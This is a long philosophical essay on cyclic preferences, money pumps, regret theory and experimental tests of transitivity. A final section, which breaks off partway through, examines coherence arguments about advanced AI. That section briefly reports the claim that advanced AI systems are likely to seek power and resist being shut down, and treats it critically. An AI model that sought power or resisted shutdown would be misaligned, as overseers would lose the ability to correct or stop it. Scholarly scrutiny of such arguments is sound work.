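Michael Huemer argues that "better than" can't run in a cycle. He assumes that if W is better than X, and Y is better than Z, then W and Y together are better than X and Z together, provided that the things don't affect one another's value. Suppose A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Giving A, B and C to three people who never meet should then be better than giving them B, C and A respectively, because each person gets something better. But both cases contain the same three things, so if it doesn't matter who gets which, the collection is better than itself. Dougherty used the same rearrangement to take money from Jones and leave her with the three pints of ice cream she started with.

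*The paradox of group beneficence* (1991) presents a similar choice about benefits too small to perceive. Derek Parfit held that in such cases people should join the group that does the most good together, instead of maximising the difference each person makes. According to the paper, his defence of this view implies either that each outcome is less beneficial than itself or that "less beneficial than" is not transitive.

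Jacob Nebel's argument adds the same pleasure to every pain in the series. The pleasure is large enough to outweigh the long ache at the end, making that combination good, but too small to outweigh the agony at the start. The first combination is not good and the last one is, so somewhere a combination that isn't good comes just before one that is. But each pain is supposed to be worse than the one before it, and adding the same pleasure to both shouldn't change that. Something good would then be worse than something that isn't good, which Nebel considers impossible. An opponent could deny that any pleasure outweighs the ache without outweighing the agony, or claim that adding the pleasure can reverse a comparison. The first answer is hard to reconcile with the belief that the ache is much less bad than the agony.

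The same reasoning applies to Andreou's categories. Setting 0 is not terrible and setting 1,000 is, so at some point, perhaps a vague one, the self-torturer passes from a setting that isn't terrible to one that is, and he prefers the terrible one. Andreou can accept this, because a person may prefer an option that he places in a worse category. But it is much harder to accept that a terrible outcome is better than one that isn't terrible.

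### From what is better to what to prefer

If Rachels and Temkin are right, and it is rational to prefer what is better, cyclic preferences can be a correct response to the facts. The Upfront Money Pump would still work on someone with such preferences, but it would only show that people can lose money by having accurate preferences.

The self-torturer cares only about money and pain, so his preferences look like judgments about which outcome is better for him. If they are, and "better than" is transitive, at least one of them is mistaken, though making a mistake is not always irrational. A blog post, *Puzzle of Self Torturer* (2011), distinguishes the setting he should rationally choose from the one that would in fact be best for him. He may have no way to find out exactly which setting is best.

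The self-torturer is a little like an author who believes every sentence in her book but expects the book to contain an error somewhere. She can reasonably publish it, because one error will do little harm. But the self-torturer acts on all his judgments about the steps, and the harm from those steps adds up. Once he knows that these judgments can't all be true, finding each one convincing on its own is a poor reason to act on all of them.

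The academic may be in a different position, because she may prefer the assistant professorship to the full professorship without judging it better. If so, a proof that "better than" is transitive gives her no reason to change her preferences. But if she describes them by saying she likes one job more than another, a similar argument could apply, because "likes more" is also a comparative.

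## Gambles compared state by state: regret theory and utilities for pairs

Some comparisons form a cycle without anyone making a mistake, as three dice can show. The red die has the numbers 2, 4 and 9, the white die 1, 6 and 8, and the blue die 3, 5 and 7, with each number on two faces. Two players roll one die each, and the higher number wins.

Red's 2 and 4 each beat only white's 1, and its 9 beats all three of white's numbers, so red beats white in five of the nine equally likely cases. White's 6 beats blue's 3 and 5, and its 8 beats all of blue's numbers, so white beats blue with probability 5/9. Blue's 3 beats red's 2, and its 5 and 7 each beat red's 2 and 4, so blue also beats red with probability 5/9.

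Suppose a player who only wants to win chooses between two of the dice, and her opponent gets the other. She should take red over white, white over blue, and blue over red. Her choices form a cycle because each die's chance of winning depends on the die it faces. Red wins with probability 5/9 against white but 4/9 against blue. She is ranking pairs, each made up of her die and her opponent's, and her chance of winning is a utility function for those pairs.

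Nobody can charge her for each trade around the cycle, either. If she holds the red die against blue, she would pay to exchange dice with her opponent, which raises her chance of winning from 4/9 to 5/9. If someone then offers to give her the white die and pass her blue die to the opponent, her chance would stay at 5/9, so she would pay nothing for that trade.

Now suppose there is no opponent and she wins the number she rolls, in dollars. Each die pays $5 on average, but she prefers whichever of two dice is more likely to pay more. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt 2017) examines this rule for comparing lotteries in detail. Her preferences among the dice form a cycle, even though her ranking of the prizes, from $1 to $9, does not. Without an opponent, it is less obvious why the die she turned down should matter to her.

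### Regret for the other gamble

Regret theory explains why someone might compare gambles state by state. David Bell set it out in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982), and Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published their version in the same year. Someone who takes one gamble feels regret if she learns that the other would have paid more, and is glad if it would have paid less. The theory says that she anticipates these feelings. For each state of the world, she compares what she would get with what the other gamble would have paid, and assigns a number to the difference. She then averages these numbers, weighted by the probabilities of the states, and prefers the first gamble if the average is positive.

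This example has three equally likely states and three gambles, f, g and h. The number for each state is the cube of the difference, and we can use totals instead of averages because the states are equally likely.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize from f | 1 | 2 | 3 | |
| Prize from g | 2 | 3 | 1 | |
| Prize from h | 3 | 1 | 2 | |
| Taking f instead of g | −1 | −1 | 8 | 6 |
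| Taking g instead of h | −1 | 8 | −1 | 6 |
| Taking h instead of f | 8 | −1 | −1 | 6 |

She prefers f to g, g to h, and h to f, although all three gambles give the same chances of the same prizes.

Cubing the differences makes one large regret worse than two small ones that add up to the same amount. If a difference of 2 counted twice as much as a difference of 1, every total would be 0 and she would be indifferent. If it counted less than twice as much, the cycle would run the other way. Someone who asks only which gamble is likelier to pay more has this reversed cycle, since g pays more than f in two states out of three.

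The cycle also depends on the gambles sharing the same states. If a separate draw settled each gamble, she would be as likely to win 3 and miss 1 as to win 1 and miss 3, and the total would be 0. Cubing the differences does not produce a cycle among the dice either. Over the nine possible pairs of rolls, the cubed differences total 216 in favour of red over white, 108 for red over blue and 108 for blue over white, so red ranks first and white last.

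### A number for each pair

The decision theorist Peter Fishburn generalised the idea in 1982. His theory uses a function φ(x, y) that is positive if the agent prefers x to y, negative if she prefers y to x, and 0 if she is indifferent, with φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y). Fishburn and LaValle (1987) point out in *A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under Uncertainty* that the ordinary theory is the special case in which φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y). These differences sum to zero around a cycle, so they can't all be positive, as cyclic preferences would require. A general φ can represent such preferences, for example with φ(A, B) = φ(B, C) = φ(C, A) = 1.

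We can construct such a function for any agent by assigning 1, 0 or −1 to each pair, so its existence is as uninformative as Shah's rewards for doing whatever one does. The theory becomes informative when it extends φ to lotteries. To compare two lotteries, we take every pair of prizes, one from each lottery, multiply φ for that pair by the probability of drawing it, and add up the products. If the agent prefers A to B with strength a, and B to C with strength b, then φ for an even chance of A or C against B is (a − b)/2.

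Those strengths are measurable. *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet* (2023) derives a formula for the mixture of A and C that the agent finds as good as B. In this case, the probability of A in that mixture is b/(a + b). If she is indifferent when that probability is one in five, then a is four times b.

Brandl and Brandt prove that a person's preferences over lotteries can be represented by a function of Fishburn's kind exactly when they meet three conditions. Continuity requires that very small changes in the chances never undo a strict preference. Convexity requires, among other things, that if she prefers each of two lotteries to a third, she also prefers any mixture of the two to it. Symmetry governs how her indifferences among mixtures relate to one another. Fishburn justified symmetry by saying that the degree to which she prefers p to q is the negative of the degree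 to which she prefers q to p, but he was unsure whether this was a testable claim or only a convention. The conditions do not include transitivity or von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom.

A function of one option at a time may still describe such an agent's choices if they vary from day to day. Fosgerau and Rehbeck (2023), in *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability*, study people for whom the appeal of each option depends on everything else on the menu, and who choose options in proportion to their appeal. This model fits any behaviour without a further condition, and the one they add implies that raising an option's value never makes people choose it less often. They prove that such a person makes the same choices as someone who sets the probability of choosing each option to maximise average value minus a cost that depends on those probabilities. But the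 proof covers one menu at a time, and the cost may differ between menus, so it doesn't provide a single utility function for all three pairs in a cycle.

### The best lottery over a cycle

Tullock objected that an agent with cyclic preferences over A, B and C will always prefer one of the others to whichever she takes. In Fishburn's theory, if she can also choose any lottery over the three, there is at least one lottery to which she prefers no other option.

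Suppose she prefers A to B with strength a, B to C with strength b, and C to A with strength c. (The circle runs in the opposite direction to the academic's, but this makes no difference to the argument.) Let the lottery give A, B and C with probabilities p, q and r. Its comparisons with the three options are

with A: cr − aq, with B: ap − br, with C: bq − cp.

All three are 0 when p, q and r are in the ratio b : c : a. The lottery's comparison with every mixture of A, B and C is then also 0, so she prefers none of them to it. No other lottery over the three has this property.

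Each option's weight comes from the strength of the preference between the other two, as in rock, paper, scissors. If a win for rock over scissors counted four times as much as any other win, players would be tempted to choose rock, so a careful player would choose paper more often. With strengths of 40, 10 and 10, the best lottery gives A and B one chance in six each and C two chances in three. When the strengths are equal, as with the dice or with f, g and h, each option gets a third. If a player picks her die this way and her opponent doesn't see her choice before making his, she wins half the time on average whatever he picks, provided they roll again after a tie.

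For longer or more complicated cycles, John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that a best lottery exists. We imagine a game in which two players each choose a lottery, and the second pays the first the value of φ for the pair. The game is symmetric, so by the theorem each player can choose a lottery that doesn't lose on average, whatever the other player chooses. The agent prefers no other lottery to that one.

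The strengths of 40, 10 and 10 come from an example by Brandl and Brandt in which 100 delegates vote on how to divide a national budget. Majorities prefer proposal A to B by 40 votes, B to C by 10 and C to A by 10. A fourth proposal gets no weight. Instead of drawing lots, the delegates can average the budgets in the same proportions, which gives 25% of the money to education and 30% to health.

An agent can divide its time among states much as a gamble divides chances among outcomes. Consider again the agent that moves endlessly from A to B to C. A planner with its preferences seemed to have nothing to aim for. But if the three preferences are equally strong, and shares of time work like chances, the planner could aim to spend a third of its time in each state. That takes only two moves, so this aim gives it no reason to keep cycling.

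Brandl and Brandt also show that choosing best lotteries satisfies a version of alpha, the condition that Sen's dinner guest violated, if every set of options includes all mixtures of its members. They conclude there is little reason to demand transitivity. This is a good reply to the claim that a cyclic agent can't choose at all, at least when mixtures are available and she decides only once.

### After the draw

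Brandl and Brandt also use the best lottery against the money pump. They say that an agent who held this lottery would not be tempted to exchange it for anything offered later. They also cite Fishburn's complaint that the money pump "applies transitive thinking" to an intransitive world, because it measures the agent's losses in money. The complaint has little force against Gustafsson's version, which relies on the agent's preference for A without a fee over A with one, and doesn't need money to rank A, B and C.

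The claim about later offers is true only until the draw. Afterwards she holds A, B or C, and would pay to swap it for one of the others. When the three strengths are equal, her best lottery is the ticket with which Gustafsson's pump for self-regulating agents begins, and the academic pays one fee at the start to avoid paying two after the draw. The pump would also work if the strengths were unequal, because she is indifferent between her best lottery and any other mixture of the contracts, and so would still rather have her best lottery with one fee than another mixture with two.

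An agent who faces a series of offers also has to find her best plan. *Decision Analysis under States-Additive SSB Preferences* (1987), a survey of Fishburn's theory with applications, explains that she can calculate her best choice once she has set out the whole decision as a table of complete strategies. She can use the usual method of working back through a decision tree if her preferences are transitive.

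In the upfront pump, the academic could use such a table to draw lots among the plans that end with A, B or C and no fee. But if she draws C, she would rather pay to keep A. If she decides afresh at each offer, she compares only two options at a time, and the best lottery over two options gives her the one she prefers for certain. She then reasons backward and pays. The best lottery protects her only if she is resolute about the plan she draws, and Gustafsson's objections to resolute choice apply to her too.

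### Whether f, g and h should rank equal

Critics of regret theory make the simpler objection that f, g and h offer the same prizes with the same probabilities. In each gamble, the prizes 1, 2 and 3 each have a one-in-three chance. If someone cares about her prizes and not about the states themselves, it is hard to see why she would prefer one gamble to another.

Choosing anyway can cost her a lot. If f carries a fee of 0.3, it pays 0.7, 1.7 or 2.7. Compared with g state by state, the cubed differences are about −2.2, −2.2 and 4.9, so she still prefers f. She therefore accepts a gamble with the same chances as g but with every prize lower by 0.3. Now suppose she has to make one decision for two separate plays, paying the fee both times or neither. If she cubes the differences in her total winnings, she will refuse to pay. It seems strange that her willingness to pay should depend on whether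 she considers the plays separately or together.

A defender of regret theory can agree that the states don't matter in themselves. The comparison of f with g involves the same three differences as the comparison of g with h, and of h with f. Any rule that looks only at differences and their probabilities must treat the three comparisons alike, which it can do either by ranking the gambles in a cycle or by being indifferent between them. To argue for indifference, the critic has to assume either that cycles are irrational or that only the chances of the prizes matter. The first assumption is the point in dispute, and the second, though plausible in its own right, is not shared by a person who minds missing a better prize.

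Sushil Bikhchandani and Uzi Segal claimed in 2011 that if preferences based on regret are complete, transitive and continuous, and increase with the prizes, they are just expected utility. If so, regret can affect an agent's preferences only by making them intransitive. They also claimed that transitivity and continuity force preferences based on regret to rank any two gambles equally if they give the same chances of the same prizes. Chang and Liu (2024) give counterexamples to this second claim in *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"*. The symmetry of f, g and h means that a transitive agent of this kind must rank those three equally, but for gambles in general the critic needs a separate assumption.

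Fishburn's survey *Nontransitive Preferences in Decision Theory* (1991) contrasts researchers who attribute intransitive preferences to careless choices or faulty experiments with others who think people may truly hold them after reasoned comparison. The economist Paul Anand wrote in 2009 that economists and philosophers had dramatically changed their view of transitivity, once a cornerstone of their theory. This change of opinion is not itself an argument that cycles can be reasoned. That argument is strongest when the rejected option affects the result of the chosen one, as an opponent's die affects whether yours wins.

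### Regret as part of the outcome

Regret may have a similar effect. If she takes f over g and the first state occurs, she wins 1 and knows that she missed 2. If she takes f over h, she wins 1 and knows that she missed 3, which feels worse. We concluded in Maurice's case that a feeling is part of an outcome if the person will really have it. Winning 1 after missing 2 and winning 1 after missing 3 are then different outcomes. Her preferences among outcomes have no cycle, though her choices among the gambles still form one if we leave the feelings out of their descriptions.

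We can test whether she cares about the feeling. Suppose the prize goes to a charity and she will never learn the result, so she has no regret to fear. If she still pays extra for f over g, she cares about the comparison itself, and she is more like Herb, who thinks worse of Fiat shares because Volkswagen was available.

If the regret is real, it may also protect her in a series of offers. Loomes and Sugden (1987), in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, extend the theory to choices among more than two options. They claim that such a person would not go round a cycle forever or be pumped "into bankruptcy". This is weaker than what Gustafsson's critics need, because his argument requires only that she pay once for something she could have kept. But regret can also support the stronger claim that she never does so, if she knows the whole series in advance and will regret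 every better prize she could have had from any gamble in it, including those she turned down early on. She then compares each gamble with the same set of alternatives at every offer. Each gamble therefore has a single total for that series, which serves as its utility, and f with a fee scores lower than f without one. The backward induction argument for agents with a utility function then applies to her.

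This protection depends on which gambles she regrets missing. If she regrets only the one she has just refused, her comparisons change with every offer, and the dean can exploit her as before. If hearing about a gamble is enough to make her regret missing it, someone can demand money not to tell her about one, as the travel agent could with Maurice.

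## Tversky's gambles and shopping records: whether people's choices cycle

The academic, Maurice and the self-torturer are invented characters. The psychologist Amos Tversky designed five gambles for *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) to test whether real people choose the way these characters do.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
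| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card showed one gamble, with the prize in figures and the chance of winning as the black part of a disc. This made small differences in chance harder to judge than small differences in prize. Tversky expected some people to overlook the difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, choosing a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. The difference in chance between a and e is easy to see, so he expected the same people to choose e over a.

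Tversky began with 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed roughly this pattern in a preliminary session. Over five weekly sessions, each student chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. He mixed in other gambles so that they would not remember their earlier answers. At the end of each session, the students played one of their chosen gambles for money.

One student chose a over b in 75% of trials, b over c in 85%, c over d in 80% and d over e in 85%, but a over e in only 15%. Tversky found that six of the eight students violated transitivity in the choices they made more than half the time, all in the direction he had predicted. He judged five of the six violations too large to be due to chance.

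Because Tversky selected these students, we can't infer from their results how common such cycles are. He also gave a short version of the test to 36 students he had not selected, and 13 met his original criterion for a possible cycle. Only six did when he doubled the differences in the chance of winning between neighbouring gambles, and eight did when he cut the steps between prizes from 25 cents to 10. So the pattern depends a good deal on how the experimenter spaces the options.

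### Ignoring small differences

Tversky explained the pattern with a rule he called a lexicographic semiorder. Like dictionary order, it compares options on one feature and uses a second only to break ties, but it also treats small differences on the first feature as ties. Suppose a student picks the gamble with the better chance of winning if the chances differ by more than 2/24, and otherwise picks the one with the larger prize. She then chooses a over c and c over d for their larger prizes, but d over a for its better chance.

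The academic's preferences fit the same rule. She chooses the higher-paid post when the salaries differ by more than $500, and otherwise the higher-ranked one. Tversky's own example is an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that IQ scores are unreliable. When two candidates score within three points of each other, the employer treats them as equally intelligent and picks the more experienced one.

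Tversky tested the rule again with imaginary college applicants, described by their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. From 36 students, he selected 15 who tended to go by ability only when the applicants differed a lot in it. Their choices formed a cycle in 31% of the sets of three applicants. He calculated that his rule would produce cycles in 30%, and that 20% would be expected if the students' majority choices were transitive.

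He also described a buyer who is about to pay $2,089 for a basic car. Power steering brings the price to $2,167, which seems a small increase, and a radio for $47 and power brakes for $64 seem just as reasonable. Like the self-torturer, the buyer accepts a series of steps that each seem worth taking, and after more such additions the car costs $2,593. He may then prefer the basic model, since the extras together are not worth $504 to him.

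People can have cyclic preferences without ignoring any information. Tversky considered a broader family of rules, in which a person takes the difference between two options on each feature, applies a function to each difference, and adds up the results. He proved that when options have three or more features, such a rule is transitive only if every function is a straight line, so that doubling a difference doubles its effect on the total. With two features, the two functions need only have the same shape, apart from a change of scale. Regret theory belongs to this family if we treat states of the world as features. Someone who cubes the differences in three states and adds them up uses all the information, but her preferences will still form a cycle among some gambles.

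### One ranking or several

If a student chooses gamble a over gamble b in 15 of 20 trials, it isn't obvious what she prefers. Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if she chose it more than half the time. He tested for weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if she chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, she also chooses x over z at least half the time.

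Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), show how someone can fail this test without ever having a cyclic preference. A student called Jim meets his adviser three times a week and each time offers her a choice of two places. She picks the one closer to where she has just been teaching. Her ranking is alumni centre, library, coffee shop on Mondays; library, coffee shop, alumni centre on Wednesdays; and coffee shop, alumni centre, library on Fridays. Over many weeks she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle, although her ranking is transitive every day.

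Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test a different model, in which a person's ranking may change from one trial to the next but is always transitive. The model still limits how often she can make each choice. If she ranks x above y on 90% of occasions and y above z on 90%, she must do both on at least 80%, and on all of those she ranks x above z. In general,

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1,

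where P is the share of trials in which she makes that choice. With five options there are 20 limits of this kind, and together they are all that the model requires when people have to choose one option from each pair.

Jim's adviser is exactly at the limit, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. If each choice in a three-way cycle occurs more than two-thirds of the time, changing rankings can't explain the cycle. The new test is stricter than Tversky's in some cases. Someone who chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time each, and A over C 70% of the time, has no cycle in her majority choices but exceeds the limit, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1.

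Tversky's student with the clear pattern broke six of the limits. For example, she chose a over c in 70% of trials and c over e in 60%, so she should have chosen a over e in at least 30%, or six trials. She did so in only three (15%). With only 20 trials for each pair, such a gap can easily arise by chance, and Regenwetter and colleagues find that her choices as a whole are compatible with their model. Six of the eight students broke at least one limit, but only one did so by a statistically significant margin.

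The psychologists Iverson and Falmagne had already questioned Tversky's statistics in 1985. When data violate a limit set by a hypothesis, the best-fitting model lies at the edge of what the hypothesis allows, where the usual significance test isn't valid. Using the correct test, they found that only one of the eight students significantly violated even weak stochastic transitivity.

Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students at the University of Illinois, without selecting those whose choices were likely to cycle. They used Tversky's gambles at 2007 prices, a second set in which every gamble paid $8.80 on average, and a third with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Each student chose from every pair in each set 20 times. One student significantly broke the limits in both cash sets, and nobody else did so in any set.

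Two significant results among 54 sets of choices is about as many as chance would produce if the model were true. But both came from the same person, who is more likely to be a real exception than to have produced two significant results by chance.

### What the new test can miss

Passing this test doesn't show that a person's preferences are transitive. Suppose someone prefers x to y, y to z and z to x on two days out of three, and the reverse on the third. Her preferences are cyclic every day, but over time she makes each choice as often as Jim's adviser does. Someone with a constant cycle who mistakenly chooses the option he likes less a third of the time would also choose with these frequencies. To tell these people apart from the adviser, we would have to look at which choices each person made on the same occasion.

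Regenwetter and colleagues report that their test rejected the model in 77% of simulations with randomly chosen alternatives that violated it. This suggests that the test usually detects large violations, since many of those alternatives lie far outside the model's limits. Someone whose cycle is partly hidden by mistakes may be closer to the limits, and the test could miss them more often.

Other statistical methods have given different answers. In 2005 Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson used Bayesian statistics to compare several models of Tversky's data, and their results favoured his conclusions. Regenwetter and colleagues object that the comparison left out the model in which people's rankings change.

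Even if some people's preferences do cycle, Tversky's rule may not explain why. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, attribute the continuing controversy to Tversky's statistical analysis, which did not allow for participants having different true orders of preference. Birnbaum (2010) devised three further tests and found that few people's choices fitted any rule of Tversky's type. The most common patterns fitted a model in which each gamble has its own value, so preferences are transitive. Ranyard, Montgomery, Luckman and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, compare explanations in which an advantage on one feature can make up for a disadvantage on another with explanations in which it can't.

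Fosgerau and Rehbeck doubt that choices alone can show whether someone's preferences are cyclic, because a transitive model with some randomness can match the choices of many people with cyclic preferences. They suggest using other evidence, such as brain imaging or decision times, which Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used in 2022. Decision times could help because people usually take longer when two options seem close, so a quick choice is more likely to reflect a clear preference. Choices alone might still be enough if the transitive model had to use the same cost of choosing for every pair in a cycle, which Fosgerau and Rehbeck's proof doesn't require.

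Indifference may also explain some of the cycles, because Tversky's students couldn't answer that they had no preference. Regenwetter and Davis-Stober later let people express indifference, and again found that the answers could be explained by a model in which people's rankings change but are always transitive.

### Testing regret theory

Regret theory predicts the direction of a cycle as well as its existence. If large regrets weigh disproportionately more than small ones, people should prefer f to g, g to h and h to f, not the reverse. In the 1990s Loomes, Starmer and other economists asked whether the predicted cycle was significantly more common than its opposite. They reasoned that random mistakes should produce both cycles equally often.

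That is true only in special cases. Suppose everyone ranks the gambles f, g, h from best to worst, but picks the wrong gamble 10% of the time. The predicted cycle requires one mistake, in the choice between f and h, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1%. The reverse cycle requires mistakes in both of the other choices, so its probability is 0.9%. The predicted cycle is then nine times as common as its reverse, although nobody has cyclic preferences or feels any regret.

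In 1993 Sopher and Gigliotti analysed choices on the assumption that every cycle comes from mistakes, and found no support for cyclic preferences. However, they had to assume error rates above 25% for some choices, which is high for a simple choice between two gambles unless people hardly care which one they get.

Regenwetter and colleagues also applied their model to 107 sets of group data, including several from experiments on regret. The choices in 12 sets broke the model's limits, and four of these violations were statistically significant, fewer than one would expect by chance. But each set pools many people's answers, so if a tenth of them had cyclic preferences, the pooled data could easily fail to show it.

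The two earlier studies that recorded many choices by each individual, without selecting participants because their choices cycled, had different results. Tsai and Böckenholt found no significant violations among five people, while Waite found them in four of 12 birds.

### How much a trader could take

Economists also look for cycles in shopping records. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another would have cost less, they infer that she prefers the one she bought. In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) look for cycles in these inferred preferences and calculate how much a trader could make from each cycle. Their money pump index is the trader's profit as a share of what the shopper spent on the baskets in the cycle.

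In *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, Kader (2026) gives an example with three goods and three shopping trips. The table shows what each basket would have cost on each trip, with the quantities of the three goods listed after each basket.

| Trip and prices of the three goods | Basket 1 (1, 1, 2) | Basket 2 (1, 2, 1) | Basket 3 (1, 1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip 1: $2, $1, $4 | $11, bought | $8 | $15 |
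| Trip 2: $2, $3, $1 | $7 | $9, bought | $8 |
| Trip 3: $2, $4, $3 | $12 | $13 | $15, bought |

On trip 1 a shopper buys basket 1 although basket 2 is cheaper. On trip 2 she buys basket 2 although basket 3 is cheaper, and on trip 3 she buys basket 3 although basket 1 is cheaper. So she appears to prefer basket 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1.

Suppose a trader knows all this in advance and already has basket 1. On the first trip he sells it to her for $11 and buys basket 2 from the shop for $8. On the second he sells her basket 2 for $9 and buys basket 3 for $8. On the third he sells her basket 3 for $15 and buys basket 1 for $12. He has basket 1 again and has made $3 + $1 + $3 = $7. She has spent $35, so the index for this cycle is 7/35, or 20%.

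Baskets 1 and 2 also form a cycle on their own, because on each of those two trips the other basket cost less than the one she bought. The trader could make $5 from the $20 she spent on them, or 25%. Baskets 2 and 3 form another cycle, from which he could make $3 out of $24, or 12.5%. Baskets 1 and 3 don't form a cycle, because basket 3 cost more than she spent on trip 1. The average index over the three cycles is about 19%.

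Longer records have too many possible cycles to check them all; 25 shopping trips allow more than a trillion cycles of exactly ten purchases. Echenique and colleagues therefore looked only at cycles of up to four purchases. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues (2013) proposed using the largest and smallest index instead, which a computer can find quickly. Kader estimates the average over cycles of every length by putting the purchases in random orders, drawing a manageable set of cycles from each order, and correcting for short cycles turning up more often.

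Researchers have tried all three methods on the same grocery records, which cover 494 American households and 375 goods. Kader finds at least one cycle in 396 households, or 80%. Among these, the average index is about 6% and the highest is 28%. Using only the shorter cycles gives almost the same average. Echenique and colleagues concluded that, allowing for errors in the data, they could not reject the hypothesis that the shoppers were rational. In an earlier version of their study, *Revealed Preference Tests using Supermarket Data* (2010), they described most households as "close to being rational".

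A low index doesn't necessarily mean that people choose well. The trader profits from price differences between shopping trips, so if prices hardly change, he can't make much even from someone who fills her basket at random.

These records are also weak evidence of cyclic preferences in the strict sense. In 395 of the 396 households, Kader finds at least one cycle of two purchases, which seems to imply that the household preferred each basket to the other. Since nobody can have both preferences at once, it is more likely that the household's tastes or needs changed, that it still had food in the cupboard, or that it made a mistake. A family that buys more soup in winter loses nothing by buying less in summer, even if a trader could have profited from the difference.

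### A broader measure of waste

Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, calculate the most the trader could make in total by rearranging all of a shopper's purchases. They prove that this amount equals the least she can have overspent, whatever her utility function, to reach the total utility she got from her purchases. It also equals the least utility she can have wasted if utility is measured in money and each dollar is always worth the same to her.

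This measure can show waste where there is no cycle. Suppose someone buys two apples at $2 each one week and one apple at $1 the next. A utility function that gives more apples a higher number fits both purchases, since he couldn't have bought two apples with the dollar he spent in the second week. But he spent $5 in all, and would have spent only $4 if he had bought one apple in the first week and two in the second. A trader could make the $1 difference. So this kind of trader can exploit a person who doesn't have cyclic preferences.

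### Costs and requirements

Most of Tversky's students thought that people's preferences are transitive and ought to be. Some found it hard to believe that their own choices had formed cycles. When Tversky showed one student his record in the experiment on college applicants, the student thought he must have made a mistake. After hearing the rule that might explain his choices, he called it reasonable. MacCrimmon's 1965 study of business executives suggests that people who see their own cycles tend to change their choices to remove them. They may have recognised a mistake or wanted to look consistent to the experimenter.

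Tversky doubted that the behaviour was irrational. Comparing options one feature at a time and ignoring small differences saves effort, and usually leads to nearly the same choice as a full evaluation. In his gambles, taking the larger prize from a neighbouring pair lowers the average payout by at most 13 cents. He added that people who use such shortcuts assume nobody has arranged the options to exploit them, as he had in his experiments.

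This defence matters if rationality means coping well with the situations a person is likely to face. Experiments and shopping records can then help by showing how often cycles occur and how much money they cost people. But Gustafsson's argument requires only one possible situation in which a cycle would cause trouble, so his conclusion would not change even if no shopper had ever lost money through a cycle.

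## The pizza customer: what coherence arguments claim about advanced AI

Some AI researchers use preference cycles as the simplest case in an argument about how capable machines will behave. In Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), a pizza customer prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. He is about to get a slice with mushrooms and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. Before it arrives, the seller offers to switch him to onions, then to mushrooms, both for free, and he accepts each time. He ends up with the mushroom slice he would have had anyway and is a penny poorer.

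Looking ahead would protect the customer, as it protected the academic from the dean's original scheme. An argument against a customer who looks ahead therefore needs a stronger scheme, such as the Upfront Money Pump.

Yudkowsky calls the customer's behaviour a dominated strategy because the customer would have done strictly better by keeping his slice and his penny. The objection must be to losing the penny, because whichever slice he eats, he prefers another that he could have had. If that were enough to make a strategy dominated, every strategy open to him would be dominated. Any of the six ways of ranking the toppings from best to worst would have saved him the penny, and the argument gives no reason to choose one ranking over another.

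### From toppings to expected utility

A ranking of toppings is much less than a utility function whose expected value guides choices under uncertainty. Yudkowsky tries to get from one to the other with further examples. In one, Alice starts with eight apples and an orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She now has five apples and an orange, so she has lost three apples and gained nothing. No fixed exchange rate fits her trades, because she values an orange at four apples or more in the first and at two or less in the second.

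Yudkowsky claims that whenever no consistent set of exchange rates fits someone's trades, she could have ended up with more of some fruit and no less of any other. He adds that the options must be small enough, and the claim can fail when they aren't. Suppose Alice may take ten apples, ten oranges, or four of each. If she takes four of each, neither of the other baskets would have given her at least as much of both fruits, but no exchange rate makes her basket worth the most.

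The last step brings in chance. If an orange is worth two apples to Alice and a plum is worth half an apple, she should trade an apple for a coin toss that wins her either an orange or three plums, because either prize is worth more to her than the apple. Expected utility theory also covers bets that may turn out badly, weighting each result by its probability. These probabilities have to be consistent too. Someone who gives heads a 60% chance and tails a 70% chance would pay up to $1.30 for two tickets, one that pays $1 on heads and one that pays $1 on tails, although together they always pay exactly $1.

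Yudkowsky thinks many such results point to expected utility. He concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but argues that a powerful machine may still look coherent to us if we can't see where it is losing.

Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) sets out the general argument. According to the first premise, theorems show that agents who cannot be represented as maximising expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies. The second premise is that sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue such strategies. The conclusion is that we will be able to represent these systems as maximising expected utility. The argument's proponents often add that such systems are likely to seek power and resist being shut down. That prediction needs a further premise about what the utility function ranks, because any behaviour maximises some utility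 function over whole histories.

### What the theorems say

Thornley rejects the first premise. He goes through the theorems that people cite for it and finds that none of them supports it.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it doesn't support the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem | We can represent an agent as maximising expected utility exactly when its preferences meet four axioms | It doesn't mention dominated strategies |
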